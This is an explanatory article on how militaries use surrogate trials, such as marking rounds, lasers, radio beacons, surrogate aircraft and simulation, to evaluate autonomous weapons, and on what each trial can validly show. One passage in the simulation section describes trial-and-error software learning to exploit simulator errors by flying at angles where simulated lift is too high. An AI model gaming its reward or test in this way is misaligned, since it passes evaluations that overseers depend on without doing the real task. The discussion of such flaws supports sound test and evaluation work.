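# Validity of surrogate trials for evaluating lethal autonomous weapons

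## What is a surrogate trial, and when is one valid?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Most weapons are simple to test in principle, for example by firing a gun at a steel plate and measuring the hole. But an autonomous weapon also chooses its targets, and nobody can fully test that choice without letting the weapon choose among living people. Militaries therefore run surrogate trials, in which something harmless or artificial replaces part of real combat: the munition, the target, the enemy, the civilians, the vehicle or aircraft, or the setting.

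A surrogate trial is valid, roughly, when its result supports the claim someone wants to make about the weapon in war. People make many different claims about the same weapon, and a trial that is good evidence for one may be nearly worthless for another.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It is broad enough to include missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals and even landmines, as Lundgren and Wood point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Some governments have preferred a much narrower definition. The British defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it owned no autonomous weapons.

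A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular column of tanks on a ridge. A weapon that searches for members of a class, such as any tank of a given model, and attacks them unaided is autonomous. In September 2026 the chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons made the same distinction, and added that whether a system fits the group's working description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

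Testers need to know how a weapon was operated in a trial as well as what it could do. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators make the final decision on each attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). If an operator approves every shot in a trial, the hits are evidence about the operator and the software together, and much weaker evidence about the software alone. Analysts also disagree to some extent about what counts as part of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that software which assigns targets to many drones at once is itself an autonomous weapon. On that view, a trial of a single drone can leave out the part of the weapon that chooses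 targets.

### One attack, step by step

An army might send a small armed aircraft to find and destroy armoured vehicles in a valley. Its attack has five steps: detect, classify, decide, fire and assess.

The aircraft uses a camera or radar to detect a vehicle in the valley. A trial can use the real sensor, with the real hills and weather of the test range. It usually has to replace the enemy's vehicle with a captured one, a friendly one or a mock-up. It also has to replace the enemy crew, who in war would be trying hard not to be found.

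Next the software must classify the object as a tank, a truck, a tractor or a bus. A person would see a bus at a glance, but *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) explains that a machine must decide separately whether the signal means that anything is there, what kind of thing it is, and how many of them there are. The software can run in a trial exactly as it would in war. The people around the vehicle cannot be real victims of war, so role-players or mannequins stand in for civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers. The test staff also know the right answer for every object because they put it there, whereas no such answer key is available in war.

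The third step is to decide whether to attack this object now. The software is real here too, as are the time and area limits its operators have set. But the trial uses a script written by the staff to replace all the facts that would make the attack right or wrong, such as the vehicle's military value or the number of families in the house next to it. Any human supervisor watching knows that nobody will die.

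Firing requires the starkest substitution. A range crew can launch a live missile at an empty hulk, or it can put people around the target and use a laser or a marking round, which is a projectile that leaves paint where it hits. It cannot responsibly fire a live missile with people around the target. Evidence about blast and evidence about people therefore come from different trials, and an analyst has to combine them.

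Last, the aircraft must assess the damage and either strike again or move on. After a paint shot, the tank drives away unharmed, so a referee or a computer declares it destroyed and someone has to pass that verdict to the aircraft. Otherwise the aircraft may attack a second time, because its sensors don't detect the burning wreck that a live shot would have left.

A trial may also use a surrogate platform, a substitute vehicle or aircraft that carries the autonomy software before the intended weapon does. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a sequence in which developers start with simulated physics, move to a small, cheap drone such as the TigerShark, then to the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, and finally to the operational aircraft. Even a foam hobby plane can supply flight data for the software to work on.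 The department acknowledges that a surrogate may differ too much from the final platform for all of its results to be meaningful.

### Two stages of testing

Engineers use developmental testing during design to find and fix faults. Operational testing comes later, before fielding, when typical users try the weapon under realistic conditions. American policy requires both for autonomous weapons. It also calls for confidence that they will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

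Finding a fault requires less realism than ruling one out. If the software steers a foam plane the wrong way, the engineers have learned something useful from an inexpensive test, even though the plane resembles no weapon. But if it steers the foam plane correctly a thousand times, they still know little about how it will fly a jet under fire. Developmental testers look for faults, so they can use crude surrogates. Operational testers have to show that the weapon is ready, which requires more realism, yet they also use surrogates, with colleagues playing the enemy and role-players standing in for civilians.

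The boundary between the two stages is becoming less sharp. The Department of Defense now wants testing to be a continuum that extends beyond fielding, partly because there are often too many possible situations to test them all before deployment.

### Why real combat cannot be the test

The most obvious reason to use a surrogate is safety, because testers stand near a machine whose behaviour they do not yet know. Even an unarmed machine can kill during testing. Sparrow and colleagues cite the self-driving Uber car that struck and killed a pedestrian during a 2018 test, when the safety driver on board failed to intervene.

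Even if every accident were avoidable, it would still be unethical to measure directly how many civilians a weapon kills, because testers would have to put civilians in its way. Using a surrogate also spares expensive prototypes from damage. Secrecy limits testing too. Testers hide some of the real conditions because outsiders who saw how the weapon picks targets could learn to fool it. They guess at others, such as a future enemy's newest decoys, because the enemy keeps them secret.

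A trial of ordinary length will probably miss many of the gravest failures, because they happen very rarely. Makers of explosives have long faced this problem. They must often show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million, or one in ten million, and Sparrow and colleagues note that no feasible number of tests can establish such a figure statistically. Engineers instead rely on analysis and on an argument that combines all the available evidence. Rare errors matter more when weapons share the same design and training, because such weapons are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment, across a whole force.

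Surrogate trials help somewhat with rare events, because staff can stage them on purpose. For example, they can have a role-player surrender fifty times in a morning. But these trials don't show how often such events occur in war, and staff can stage only the events that somebody has thought of.

### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists and social scientists also have to measure things they cannot observe directly, and they distinguish several ways a result can be misleading. Four of these matter for weapons trials.

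Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A count of buses hit, for example, does not measure how many lawful targets the weapon chose. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes a relevant case in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). An army uses a civilian bus to carry troops, and the weapon strikes the bus after it has returned to purely civilian use. The bus may look the same, but it is now a protected civilian object. A trial that scored the hit as a success would count a mistaken engagement, meaning an attack on a person or object that is not a lawful target, in the weapon's favour.

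The size of this gap depends on the target. Tanks, military radars and warships are military by their nature, and the ICRC judges the risk of striking a protected object to be significantly lower with them. Hits are a tolerable measure of lawful selection for a weapon that attacks only warships, but a poor one for a weapon that targets people, because a wounded or surrendering soldier may wear the same uniform as one who is fighting. Counting only mistakes is also inadequate, since a weapon that never fires would get a perfect score. The Department of Defense guards against this by defining the reduction of failures as something to achieve "while meeting mission objectives". A usable score therefore needs at least two numbers, one for lawful targets attacked and one for mistaken engagements.

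Internal validity concerns whether the autonomy caused the result. If a weapon holds its fire when a role-player raises both hands, the software may have recognised a surrender, or dust may have blinded the camera. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perceiving, reasoning and selecting, and stress that a bad outcome alone does not show which of these went wrong, or whether the sensor broke. The same holds for a good outcome, which tends to attract less investigation. A weapon may pick out the right vehicle only because it was the one warm object on the range. Sparrow and colleagues propose recording what happens inside the software as well as what the weapon does.

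A trial has external validity if its result holds under conditions other than those tested. A weapon that recognises tanks on a dry, open range, for example, may not recognise them in a wet town. Engineers call this difference between the conditions of testing and use a distribution shift. In many fields, a tester would handle it by sampling conditions in proportion to how often they occur. For autonomous systems, nobody is likely to know those proportions, even without an enemy trying to change them.

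No international agreement specifies how varied test environments must be. The ICRC urged states to keep a draft requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", along with requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable. The text the expert group adopted in September no longer refers to predictability or reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

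A trial has predictive validity if its results forecast what happens in combat. For example, if testers count two mistaken engagements per thousand attacks, the rate in war should be close to two per thousand. An analyst can argue for external validity by showing that the test range resembles the battlefield, but establishing predictive validity requires comparing the forecast with a record of what the weapon did in battle.

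### What medicine asks of a proxy

Medical researchers have long struggled with this last problem. They want to know whether a drug keeps people alive, but deaths can take years to count, so they often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure, which they call a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate endpoint is trustworthy only when studies have shown that changes in it track changes in the real outcome.

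An association between the proxy and the outcome is not enough to make a surrogate trial valid. Heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s reasonably gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more patients died on them than on the placebo.

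For weapons, the proxy is the trial score and the outcome is the rate of mistaken engagements in war. The useful evidence would be a series of weapons, or of software versions, in which higher trial scores were followed by lower rates of mistaken engagements in war. A single weapon that scored well and then had a low rate would prove little, because it would not show whether the rate varies with the score.

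Such a series is hard to find. Just Security interprets American policy as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, which would leave the United States with no combat record for that class. Elsewhere, observers disagree about which attacks were autonomous. A 2021 UN report described the possible autonomous use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, in Libya. Some analysts concluded that it had operated with full autonomy, which its maker disputes. Ukrainian intelligence calls Russia's V2U drone autonomous, but CSIS holds that no country has yet fielded true autonomy from search to strike, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. Nobody can calculate an error rate without agreement on which attacks to count.

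Errors are at least as hard to count as attacks. After a strike, there may be no one on the ground who can establish who the dead were, and an army that does know has reasons not to say. The comparison between trial and battle is also uncontrolled, because the enemy adapts and developers change the software in between. The Department of Defense recommends logging the behaviour of autonomous systems after fielding, which would supply part of the missing record. A log can show that the software classified a truck as hostile, but finding out whether the truck was hostile requires a separate inquiry.

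### One trial, two claims

The shortage of proof affects some claims more than others. Suppose an automatic gun turret fires a hundred marking rounds at moving wooden boards, and ninety-five land within ten centimetres of the point of aim. This trial is strong evidence that the turret points accurately, because accuracy is measured by distance from the aim point and the motor records show whether the software did the steering. Since the real outcome is only a hole in a board, the army can also validate the proxy by repeating the test with live ammunition against the same boards and checking how well the paint marks predicted where the bullets hit.

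Now suppose that the manufacturer offers the same hundred shots as evidence that the turret spares civilians. There were no civilians in the trial, so it has no bearing on the claim. The army could add role-players in bright vests, but it would then learn only whether the software recognises bright vests. More realistic clothing, better scripts and a mock village would each make the evidence somewhat more relevant, but the army could never check the results against a live trial with real civilians. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to examine the legality of new weapons. A lawyer reviewing the turret under that article needs evidence that it spares civilians, and its accuracy does not provide this, because the turret can select the wrong person and still hit that person accurately.

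## What stands in for lethal fire in live trials?

A lethal shot damages the target, takes the victim out of the fight and makes people nearby take cover. No harmless substitute reproduces all of these effects, so testers choose one according to the effects they need. Their choice also determines what they can record, because paint and laser light leave very different evidence.

### Paint, foam and compressed gas

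A paintball is a thin gelatin shell full of coloured liquid, fired from a gas gun. Armies also use paint-filled cartridges, which soldiers can fire from their ordinary rifles once an armourer has swapped a few parts. When either kind of round bursts, a referee or the victim finds the mark by eye and scores the hit under the rules of the trial. Paint on the chest might count as a death and paint on the arm as a wound.

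A paint mark shows where on the body the shot landed, which is more than many electronic systems record. It doesn't show when the shot landed or which weapon fired it, and shots that miss go unrecorded. Testers of an autonomous weapon therefore need video and a software log that they can match to each mark. Without the log, they can't tell whether a bystander was hit because the weapon chose the wrong target or because wind blew the shot off course.

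No well-documented military trial appears to have used paintballs or other marking rounds to test how an autonomous weapon chooses its targets, though armies may have run such trials without publishing them. The closest equivalent is a toy-gun contest on 22 May 2019, in which the Panama City Division of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center sent robots into a Florida hockey rink to hunt "snipers" mounted on turrets, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET. Every team used the same small wheeled vehicle and the same foam balls, and most fired them from a Nerf gun that held 100. After the handlers left the rink, each robot had to navigate it, find and shoot the snipers, and return to its starting point.

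The scoring sensibly counted wrong hits as well as right ones. Teams lost points for hitting anything other than a target and for every shot after the first ten at the same target, and they earned a bonus for speed. The robots did everything, including firing, without help, so the contest supports the claim that a cheap machine can search a small indoor space and shoot at a known type of target. C4ISRNET gives no hit rates, so it is unclear how reliably a machine can do this. The winning team had also discarded most of the Nerf design and built its own ball feed, with speed-controlled motors for greater accuracy, so it may have won as much because of a better gun as because of better software.

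### Lasers and calculated shots

Armies have trained with laser scoring since about 1980. In the standard American system, the soldier fires a blank, and a transmitter clamped to the barrel senses the shot and emits infrared pulses that encode the type of weapon and, in later versions, the individual shooter. Detectors on the target's helmet and harness read the code, and a small computer classifies the shot as a hit or a near miss and sounds a tone. Rifle codes have no effect on a tank. When a heavier weapon hits one, the computer determines whether the tank counts as destroyed by comparing a random number with a stored kill probability, which somebody estimated earlier from other evidence.

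Modern versions radio each event to a control room, so the staff learn who shot whom, with what and when. An autonomous weapon can carry the same transmitter and trigger it with its own firing command. But a person without a harness can't register as a hit, so if only the soldiers wear harnesses, the system won't record any attack on a civilian role-player. The harness is also visible to a camera. If only the enemy side wears it, software that has learned to attack people in harnesses will do well in the trial but not in a war, where nobody wears one.

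Other systems don't use a beam. At the National Training Center in California, the US Army has flown a quadcopter armed with what its developers call a surrogate rifle, to give soldiers a realistic threat to practise against. According to DefenseScoop's *Army testing out new armed quadcopter for training*, it fires "electronic rounds" instead of bullets or blanks, and the team was also evaluating a rifle powered by carbon dioxide. The developers wanted to field 10 to 50 such drones at once, which made safety a pressing concern. The quadcopter shows that an army can fly a drone with a harmless weapon among troops, but it wasn't a trial of autonomous targeting.

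Electronic rounds have no recoil. A 4-gram bullet leaving the barrel at 900 metres per second would push a 20-kilogram drone backwards at about 0.18 metres per second. Ten rounds fired in one second would leave the drone moving at nearly 2 metres per second if the autopilot did not correct for it. A drone that holds steady while firing electronic rounds might therefore scatter real ones widely.

The same Army team plans to use geometric pairing to imitate drones that crash into their targets. A computer uses the positions of the shooter and target and the direction of the shot to calculate whether the shot would have hit. This can simulate a drone exploding against a truck without anything touching the truck. The result depends on accurate measurements. At 300 metres, an error of one degree in the barrel's direction moves the calculated impact by about 5 metres. That may matter little for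 a large bomb, but it makes a rifle shot impossible to score.

Researchers from Georgia Tech and the Naval Postgraduate School used a similar calculation when they set two swarms of drones against each other on 9 February 2017. Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* reports that each team brought ten foam-winged aircraft to Camp Roberts in California, but two had technical trouble at launch, so the contest became ten against eight. A computer on the ground determined when one aircraft would have been in a position to attack another. The teams flew three sorties to compare different algorithms. Safety pilots stood by, and the people in charge sent only high-level commands, such as an order to engage.

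The aircraft were physically identical, so differences in hardware couldn't explain a win. But they didn't have to detect or classify anything, since satellite positioning gave each aircraft the location of all the others. The software controlled manoeuvring and the choice of when to attack an opponent whose identity and location were already known. The result supports the claim that two autonomous swarms can fly against each other and that researchers can compare their tactics. Three sorties with unequal sides would be weak evidence about whose tactics were better, and the contest couldn't test whether the swarms would recognise an enemy.

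### Enemies that broadcast

Radio beacons make recognition easier still. In a simple setup, a beacon representing an enemy fighter transmits a code, which a robot reads when it comes close enough. If the robot's software selects an attack, a computer marks the fighter as dead, and the log then contains the time, the robot and the target. This method leaves out nearly everything that makes a person hard to identify, because the code identifies the target.

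The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran an exercise of this kind about 40 miles south of Seattle in August 2020. Several dozen drones and small ground robots searched a group of buildings for imaginary terrorists. Instead of weapons, they carried radio transmitters that simulated encounters with friendly and enemy robots. One person couldn't have followed so many machines closely, so the operators set an overall objective and the software worked out a plan. Some robots surrounded buildings and others carried out surveillance. Some identified and attacked beacons that represented enemy fighters, and simulated explosives disabled a few of the robots.

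This was almost certainly the fourth field experiment of DARPA's swarm programme, OFFSET, which ExecutiveBiz places at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State. The programme ran six experiments of increasing difficulty, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). At least some of the robots planned, searched and decided to attack autonomously, so the exercise is useful evidence about how a large group of machines divides up work and where a human supervisor becomes a bottleneck. It doesn't show that the robots could tell a fighter from a resident, because the beacons stood in for that ability, which the software didn't yet have. The programme's manager, Timothy Chung, said the project presumed that algorithms would eventually become reliable enough at identifying enemies.

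### Live munitions and empty targets

Testers can use real explosives when the target is an empty vehicle and nobody is nearby. They inspect the hole, measure the damage and compare both with film and the flight log. They learn whether the warhead works and how accurate the guidance is, but not how the weapon would perform against a crewed vehicle that can drive off, hide or shoot back.

The trial that came closest to a complete autonomous attack took place in January 2026 on a snow-covered range at Karlskoga, Sweden. People defined the mission and pressed the start button. A small drone's software then detected and ranked objects on the range, flew the drone to the one it had scored highest, an armoured engineering vehicle, and dropped an explosive. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported the strike that September and added that the drone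 had relied on a map drawn by people. A Ukrainian summary of the story, InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), says that a pilot stood by throughout with a continuous link to the drone but never had to intervene.

The software's developer explains how this works in what appears to be an account of the same trial, Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). A small neural network on the drone examines about 30 camera images a second and labels the vehicles in them. To work out how far away a vehicle is, the software uses the geometry of a simple camera:

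distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the image

The real height comes from a stored description of each vehicle type. The software averages its estimates over many images, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. It then ranks the vehicles using a weighted formula based on type, number of sightings and confidence. If it loses sight of the chosen vehicle, the drone flies to the last known position and looks again.

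The formula makes the position estimate depend on the label. If the software mistakes a 3-metre-tall vehicle for a type that is 4 metres tall, it will place the vehicle a third too far away. Scaleout found errors of 0.5 to 5 per cent in single images, and the averaged positions were within 1 to 2 metres of the true ones. These results are good evidence that the software can locate a vehicle in the cold and fog of a Swedish winter, but weaker evidence that it can choose the right vehicle, because the company doesn't report how many runs it made or how many labels were wrong.

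The accounts also disagree on basic facts. Scaleout lists the target types as a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, and names the aircraft as an Airolit S1. InternetUA describes an engineering vehicle and a drone called ALMA made by BAE Systems, and notes that BAE's press release about the three-day event didn't mention a hit. One vehicle may have stood in for another, as often happens on test ranges. Scaleout says the drone can work without a network connection, but if the link stayed up throughout, the trial showed only that the drone didn't need commands, not how it behaves when an enemy cuts the link.

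Other trials with live munitions have left the choice of target to people. Prus reports in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* that one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three targets at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 13 January 2026. The drones carried warheads that turn a metal plate into an armour-piercing slug. Auterion, which supplied the software, says the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the lethal effects, while the software handled navigation, formation flying and the final approach. The strike therefore supports claims about coordination and guidance.

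Defence Industry Europe's *British troops trial first AI-enabled ground-to-air strike chain in Kenya* describes an exercise in which a ground robot identified an armoured target and sent the data to a headquarters, which triggered a strike by a separate drone. The exercise tested how well these parts connect. People at the headquarters could have caught any error by the robot, so the strike's success is weak evidence of how often the robot makes one.

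### What happens to the physics

| Substitute | Range | Flight path | Leaves and walls | Blast | Fear of being hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking round | Tens of metres | Slow and steeply curved | Twigs and thin boards stop it | None | A sting at close range |
| Laser | Similar to the real weapon | Straight and instantaneous | Leaves block it; glass may not | None | Some, from the noise of the blank |
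| Calculated shot | Any range with good position data | Whatever the program assumes | Correct only if the program has an accurate map | Calculated, never felt | Little or none |
| Radio beacon | Short radio range | None | Radio can pass through walls that stop bullets | None | None |
| Live munition, empty target | Full | Real | Real | Real | Nobody is there to feel it |

Paintballs and bullets fly so differently that the software has to aim them differently. Ignoring air resistance, a paintball fired at 90 metres per second takes 0.56 seconds to travel 50 metres and drops about 1.5 metres on the way. A rifle bullet fired at 900 metres per second takes a tenth of the time and drops only 1.5 centimetres. If a turret aimed paintballs as it aims bullets, most of them would hit the ground, so engineers have to give it different aiming tables for the trial. The accuracy they measure therefore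 depends partly on tables that the army will remove before using the weapon in war.

A laser beam reaches its target almost instantly, but a rifle bullet can take about 0.3 seconds to travel 300 yards (274 metres). In that time the bullet falls almost half a metre, and a truck travelling at 36 kilometres per hour moves 3 metres. A weapon firing bullets should therefore aim above and ahead of the truck, but in a trial with a simple laser that aim misses, and pointing straight at the truck scores a hit. More elaborate systems calculate the bullet's path and adjust for the drop and delay, but the result then depends on the calculation.

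The short range of marking rounds also makes it easier for the software to identify targets before firing. A person 30 metres from a camera appears ten times as tall in the image as one 300 metres away, so is much easier to tell apart from a post or a child. If a weapon is meant to fire at 300 metres, a trial with marking rounds at 30 metres may overstate both how well it classifies targets and how well it shoots. Testers could reduce this problem by letting the weapon choose its target at the full distance, then calculating whether the shot would have hit.

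Penetration matters most for people whom the weapon never detects. A rifle bullet can pass through a hedge, a car door or an interior wall and may kill somebody on the other side. A leaf can stop a laser pulse and a board can stop paint, so a trial that uses either will record no harm to the person behind. Blast raises the same difficulty over a wider area. A computer can draw a circle around the point of impact and count everybody inside it, but it needs data on where they all were and how much each wall would have protected them.

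Fear also changes what the weapon's camera records. People under real fire lie flat and hide. Role-players facing harmless fire may do so less, which could give the camera a clearer view than it would have in combat.

### Instrumented ranges and large exercises

An instrumented range is a test area that records the positions, shots and sensor data of everyone and everything taking part. Each soldier and vehicle carries a tag that finds its position by satellite and reports it by radio. When a weapon fires, a central computer identifies the target, either from a laser code or by geometric pairing, and sends the result to both sides. Staff can replay the whole event afterwards. For an autonomous weapon, they can compare the software's label for an object with the object's true identity and look for when the two diverged.

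The replay shows only tagged people and objects. If the weapon "attacks" a rock or a passing animal, the software's log may be the only record of it. Satellite positioning can also be off by several metres, which is tolerable for a column of tanks but too large an error to show which of two people standing side by side the weapon aimed at.

Large exercises add thousands of people and a more independent enemy. The US Army held its biggest Project Convergence experiment so far, Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin in California from 20 to 29 July 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that nearly 10,000 troops from five countries took part and the organisers evaluated more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations. An American cavalry regiment played the enemy, known as the opposing force, and could act freely instead of following a script.

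One of the systems, an ALTIUS-600 drone, searched for possible targets before being directed toward one. The search may have been autonomous, but the episode doesn't show that the drone can select targets by itself. The exercise was more informative about equipment under stress. The temperature reached 50.5 degrees Celsius, and the lithium-ion batteries in drones and other robots performed poorly. One drone reportedly malfunctioned in an early test. Another, a Shadow, stayed connected while the opposing force tried to jam it.

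Engineers could have found the battery problem by testing in an oven, but the exercise exposed it alongside dust, jamming and tired operators. But a busy exercise gives staff few chances to observe each system's errors. With more than 90 things to evaluate in ten days, they could hardly have repeated the same encounter enough times to measure how often a given drone picks the wrong target. The US Army said the results would help it decide what to develop or buy, which may not require knowing that error rate.

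### Demonstration, experiment or test?

Armies use the words "demonstration", "experiment" and "test" loosely, but the three provide different evidence. A demonstration shows that something can work at least once, usually in conditions the organisers have chosen. An experiment explores what a system does. The Department of Defense describes experiments as a process of discovery, separate from certification. It suggests goals that begin with "Explore the ..." and allows the criteria for judging the result to change during the experiment. A test, in the strict sense, compares performance with a requirement fixed in advance, and testers count every run, including failures.

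This flexibility is useful to engineers who don't yet know what to measure. But nobody should later cite a successful experiment as a passed test, because the criteria may have changed as the results came in. The Department of Defense warns that data from experiments may be biased or incomplete because the conditions were limited.

Labels for live trials are easily mixed up. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, call a trial at Fort Knox in Kentucky on 15 October 2026 a demonstration, while their photo captions call it a "proof-of-concept experiment" and a "live fire exercise". One of four unmanned off-road vehicles, guided by satellite images, climbed a hill while the others waited. It stopped halfway up when it detected a potential target. Two others moved forward in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away.

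The vehicles drove, searched and detected by themselves. A human operator could review what they found and decide whether to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes the rule that a person "has to approve any type of engagement". The event therefore supports the claim that robots can scout rough ground ahead of troops and pass what they find to an operator. It doesn't support a claim about autonomous attack, because a person decided whether to attack and the strike was simulated. Jason Gregory, a DARPA manager, said the team was looking for operational value and technical challenges, which best fits the definition of an experiment.

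"Live" can also refer to different parts of a trial. At Fort Knox the vehicles and terrain were real but the strike was simulated. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes a live-fire demonstration that the US Army held a month later, with coordinated drone strikes, unmanned ground vehicles and existing missile systems. Live fire improves the evidence about munitions, but not the evidence about target selection if people select the targets.

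### When the aircraft is a substitute too

Testers can also replace the machine that carries the weapon. Under the American guidance on surrogate platforms, testing moves from simulation through small drones to a modified fighter. This approach depends heavily on common interfaces. If every aircraft sends its speed, position and sensor readings to the software in the same format, engineers can move the software from one aircraft to the next without rewriting it. The Department of Defense also recommends surrogates whose behaviour is already well understood, because when a familiar aircraft does something strange, the new software is the likely cause.

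The US Navy has taken this approach with the BQM-177A, a jet-powered target drone that normally simulates an enemy missile for ships' crews to shoot at. In August 2024 it hired Shield AI to install its Hivemind piloting software on the aircraft as a test bed, according to Naval Aviation News (2025). NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation procurement command, later described a demonstration by the same company, apparently with the same aircraft, as an important step toward autonomy for the fleet. Target drones suit this work because the Navy already expects to lose some. A successful flight shows that the software can control a fast jet, but it provides no evidence about how the software chooses targets unless the trial includes some.

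The guidance doesn't specify which of a surrogate's results are likely to carry over to the final aircraft, but turning radius gives some indication. In a level turn banked at 45 degrees, an aircraft has a turning radius of about 23 metres at 15 metres per second and about 4 kilometres at 200 metres per second. Software that can wait until the last moment to turn a hobby plane away from a school would therefore have to decide far earlier in a jet.

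A faster aircraft also has less time to observe its targets. Scaleout's software improved its estimates by averaging over many images. At 20 metres per second, a drone with a camera that takes 30 images a second gets 450 images while covering 300 metres. A jet flying at 200 metres per second with the same camera gets 45 over that distance, probably with more vibration and blur. The same rules for ranking targets could therefore give worse results on the jet, because their inputs would be worse.

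Testers can check some of a surrogate's validity directly by flying the same scenarios on successive test aircraft, such as a small drone and a modified fighter. If errors on the drone predict errors on the fighter, testers have some reason to trust the drone as a surrogate for that task. If they don't, engineers learn which results to discard before the final aircraft flies.

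## How much can simulation show?

Flying each scenario on several aircraft in turn is slow and expensive, so testers run most of their scenarios on a computer. A simulation shows how the weapon's software behaves in a world that programmers built, and testers must then find out how much of that behaviour carries over to a real range. One of the best public records of such an attempt comes from tests of AI software that flies fighter jets.

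### From pure software to real aircraft

The cheapest simulations, which testers call constructive, use a program to represent the weapon, the terrain, the enemy and everyone operating equipment, and they often run much faster than real time. If a real person operates one of the simulated machines, the simulation is called virtual and usually has to run in real time.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers plug the weapon's real computer into a simulator, which sends it artificial sensor signals and moves the simulated aircraft as the computer commands. This can expose delays that a software-only simulation misses. If the computer takes 50 milliseconds to label an image, an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time. A simulator running at ten times normal speed would move the aircraft 100 metres before the label arrived, and one that paused for each label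 wouldn't move it at all. The Department of Defense warns that software built to run in real time may behave less realistically when testers speed it up.

Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces in one scenario. The US Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin used it in 2025 for Have Remy, a project on evading missiles. According to Aerospace America, a crew took off in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that serves as a surrogate platform, and used a tablet to choose a scenario and an AI agent (a program that flies the aircraft). The agent then flew the jet through violent manoeuvres to escape a simulated missile. The forces on the aircraft were real, but if the simulated missile turned more slowly than a real one, an agent could pass the test with an escape that would fail in war.

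### What simulation does better than a range

Simulation can cover far more situations than live testing. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that the company's agents complete millions of simulated dogfights a day, whereas the X-62A made 21 test flights in about ten months. A tester can vary the weather, the light and the position of every bystander at once, and may find a dangerous combination that nobody would have thought to stage.

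Simulation also makes it easy to test rare events repeatedly. If a camera fails once in 100,000 flights, a tester can make it fail in every run, at the moment a school bus enters the target area. But engineers usually have the least live data about rare events, so it is hard to check whether the simulation represents them correctly.

Simulated tests are repeatable, which helps testers find the causes of failures. A tester can replay a mistaken engagement, change only the colour of the truck, and see whether the software still attacks. On a live range, the wind and the role-players would have changed as well. After each software update, the tester can rerun every old failure overnight. Even so, the Department of Defense recommends simulation as a complement to live testing and lists overreliance on it as a risk.

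### Verified, validated and accredited

Verification checks that a simulation does what its designers specified. Validation checks that it matches the world closely enough for a stated use. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the simulation for that use. A program that simulates bombs falling in a vacuum might pass verification, if that is what its designers specified, but it would fail validation when compared with real bombs dropped through air.

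Testers validate a simulation by running it under the same conditions as a set of live trials and comparing the results. The Department of Defense advises them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose live and simulated bombs both miss by 2 metres on average, but the simulated misses never exceed 3 metres and a few of the live ones reach 15. The averages agree, but the simulation leaves out the large misses that could hit a neighbouring house. The department also recommends that the government own the simulation, so that the weapon's developer isn't evaluating its own work.

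The stated use matters because a simulation can be accurate under some conditions and badly wrong under others. The lift on an ordinary wing rises almost in a straight line as the wing tilts up into the airflow, until at roughly 15 degrees the air separates from the upper surface and the lift drops. A model fitted to flights between 0 and 10 degrees could match every one of them, then predict twice as much lift at 20 degrees as at 10, although the real wing would have stalled. More flights below 10 degrees would not reveal the error. Engineers need live data from beyond the point where the physics changes, or a theory that predicts where that point is.

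Software that learns by trial and error makes this problem worse, because it keeps whatever behavior earns a high score. If the simulation gives an aircraft too much lift at steep angles, the software may learn to fly at those angles. Engineers could therefore validate a simulation for the way human pilots fly, while the software spends most of its time in flight conditions the validation didn't cover.

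### Physics, images and behaviour

Engineers understand errors in simulated physics best, since they can measure forces and movements directly. But small errors can grow. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes an agent that Lockheed Martin built for simulated dogfights. When the team ran it on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about a millionth, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. The agent issued commands 50 times per simulated second, and the differences sometimes accumulated enough to turn a win into a loss. The team then cut off the extra decimal places during training.

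Errors in simulated sensor imagery are harder to find, because an image can look right to a person and still mislead the software. Around sunrise and sunset, for example, a parked tank and the ground beneath it can reach nearly the same apparent temperature, which makes the tank hard to see in an infrared image. A simulator that always shows tanks as warmer than the ground would overstate how well a weapon detects them at these times.

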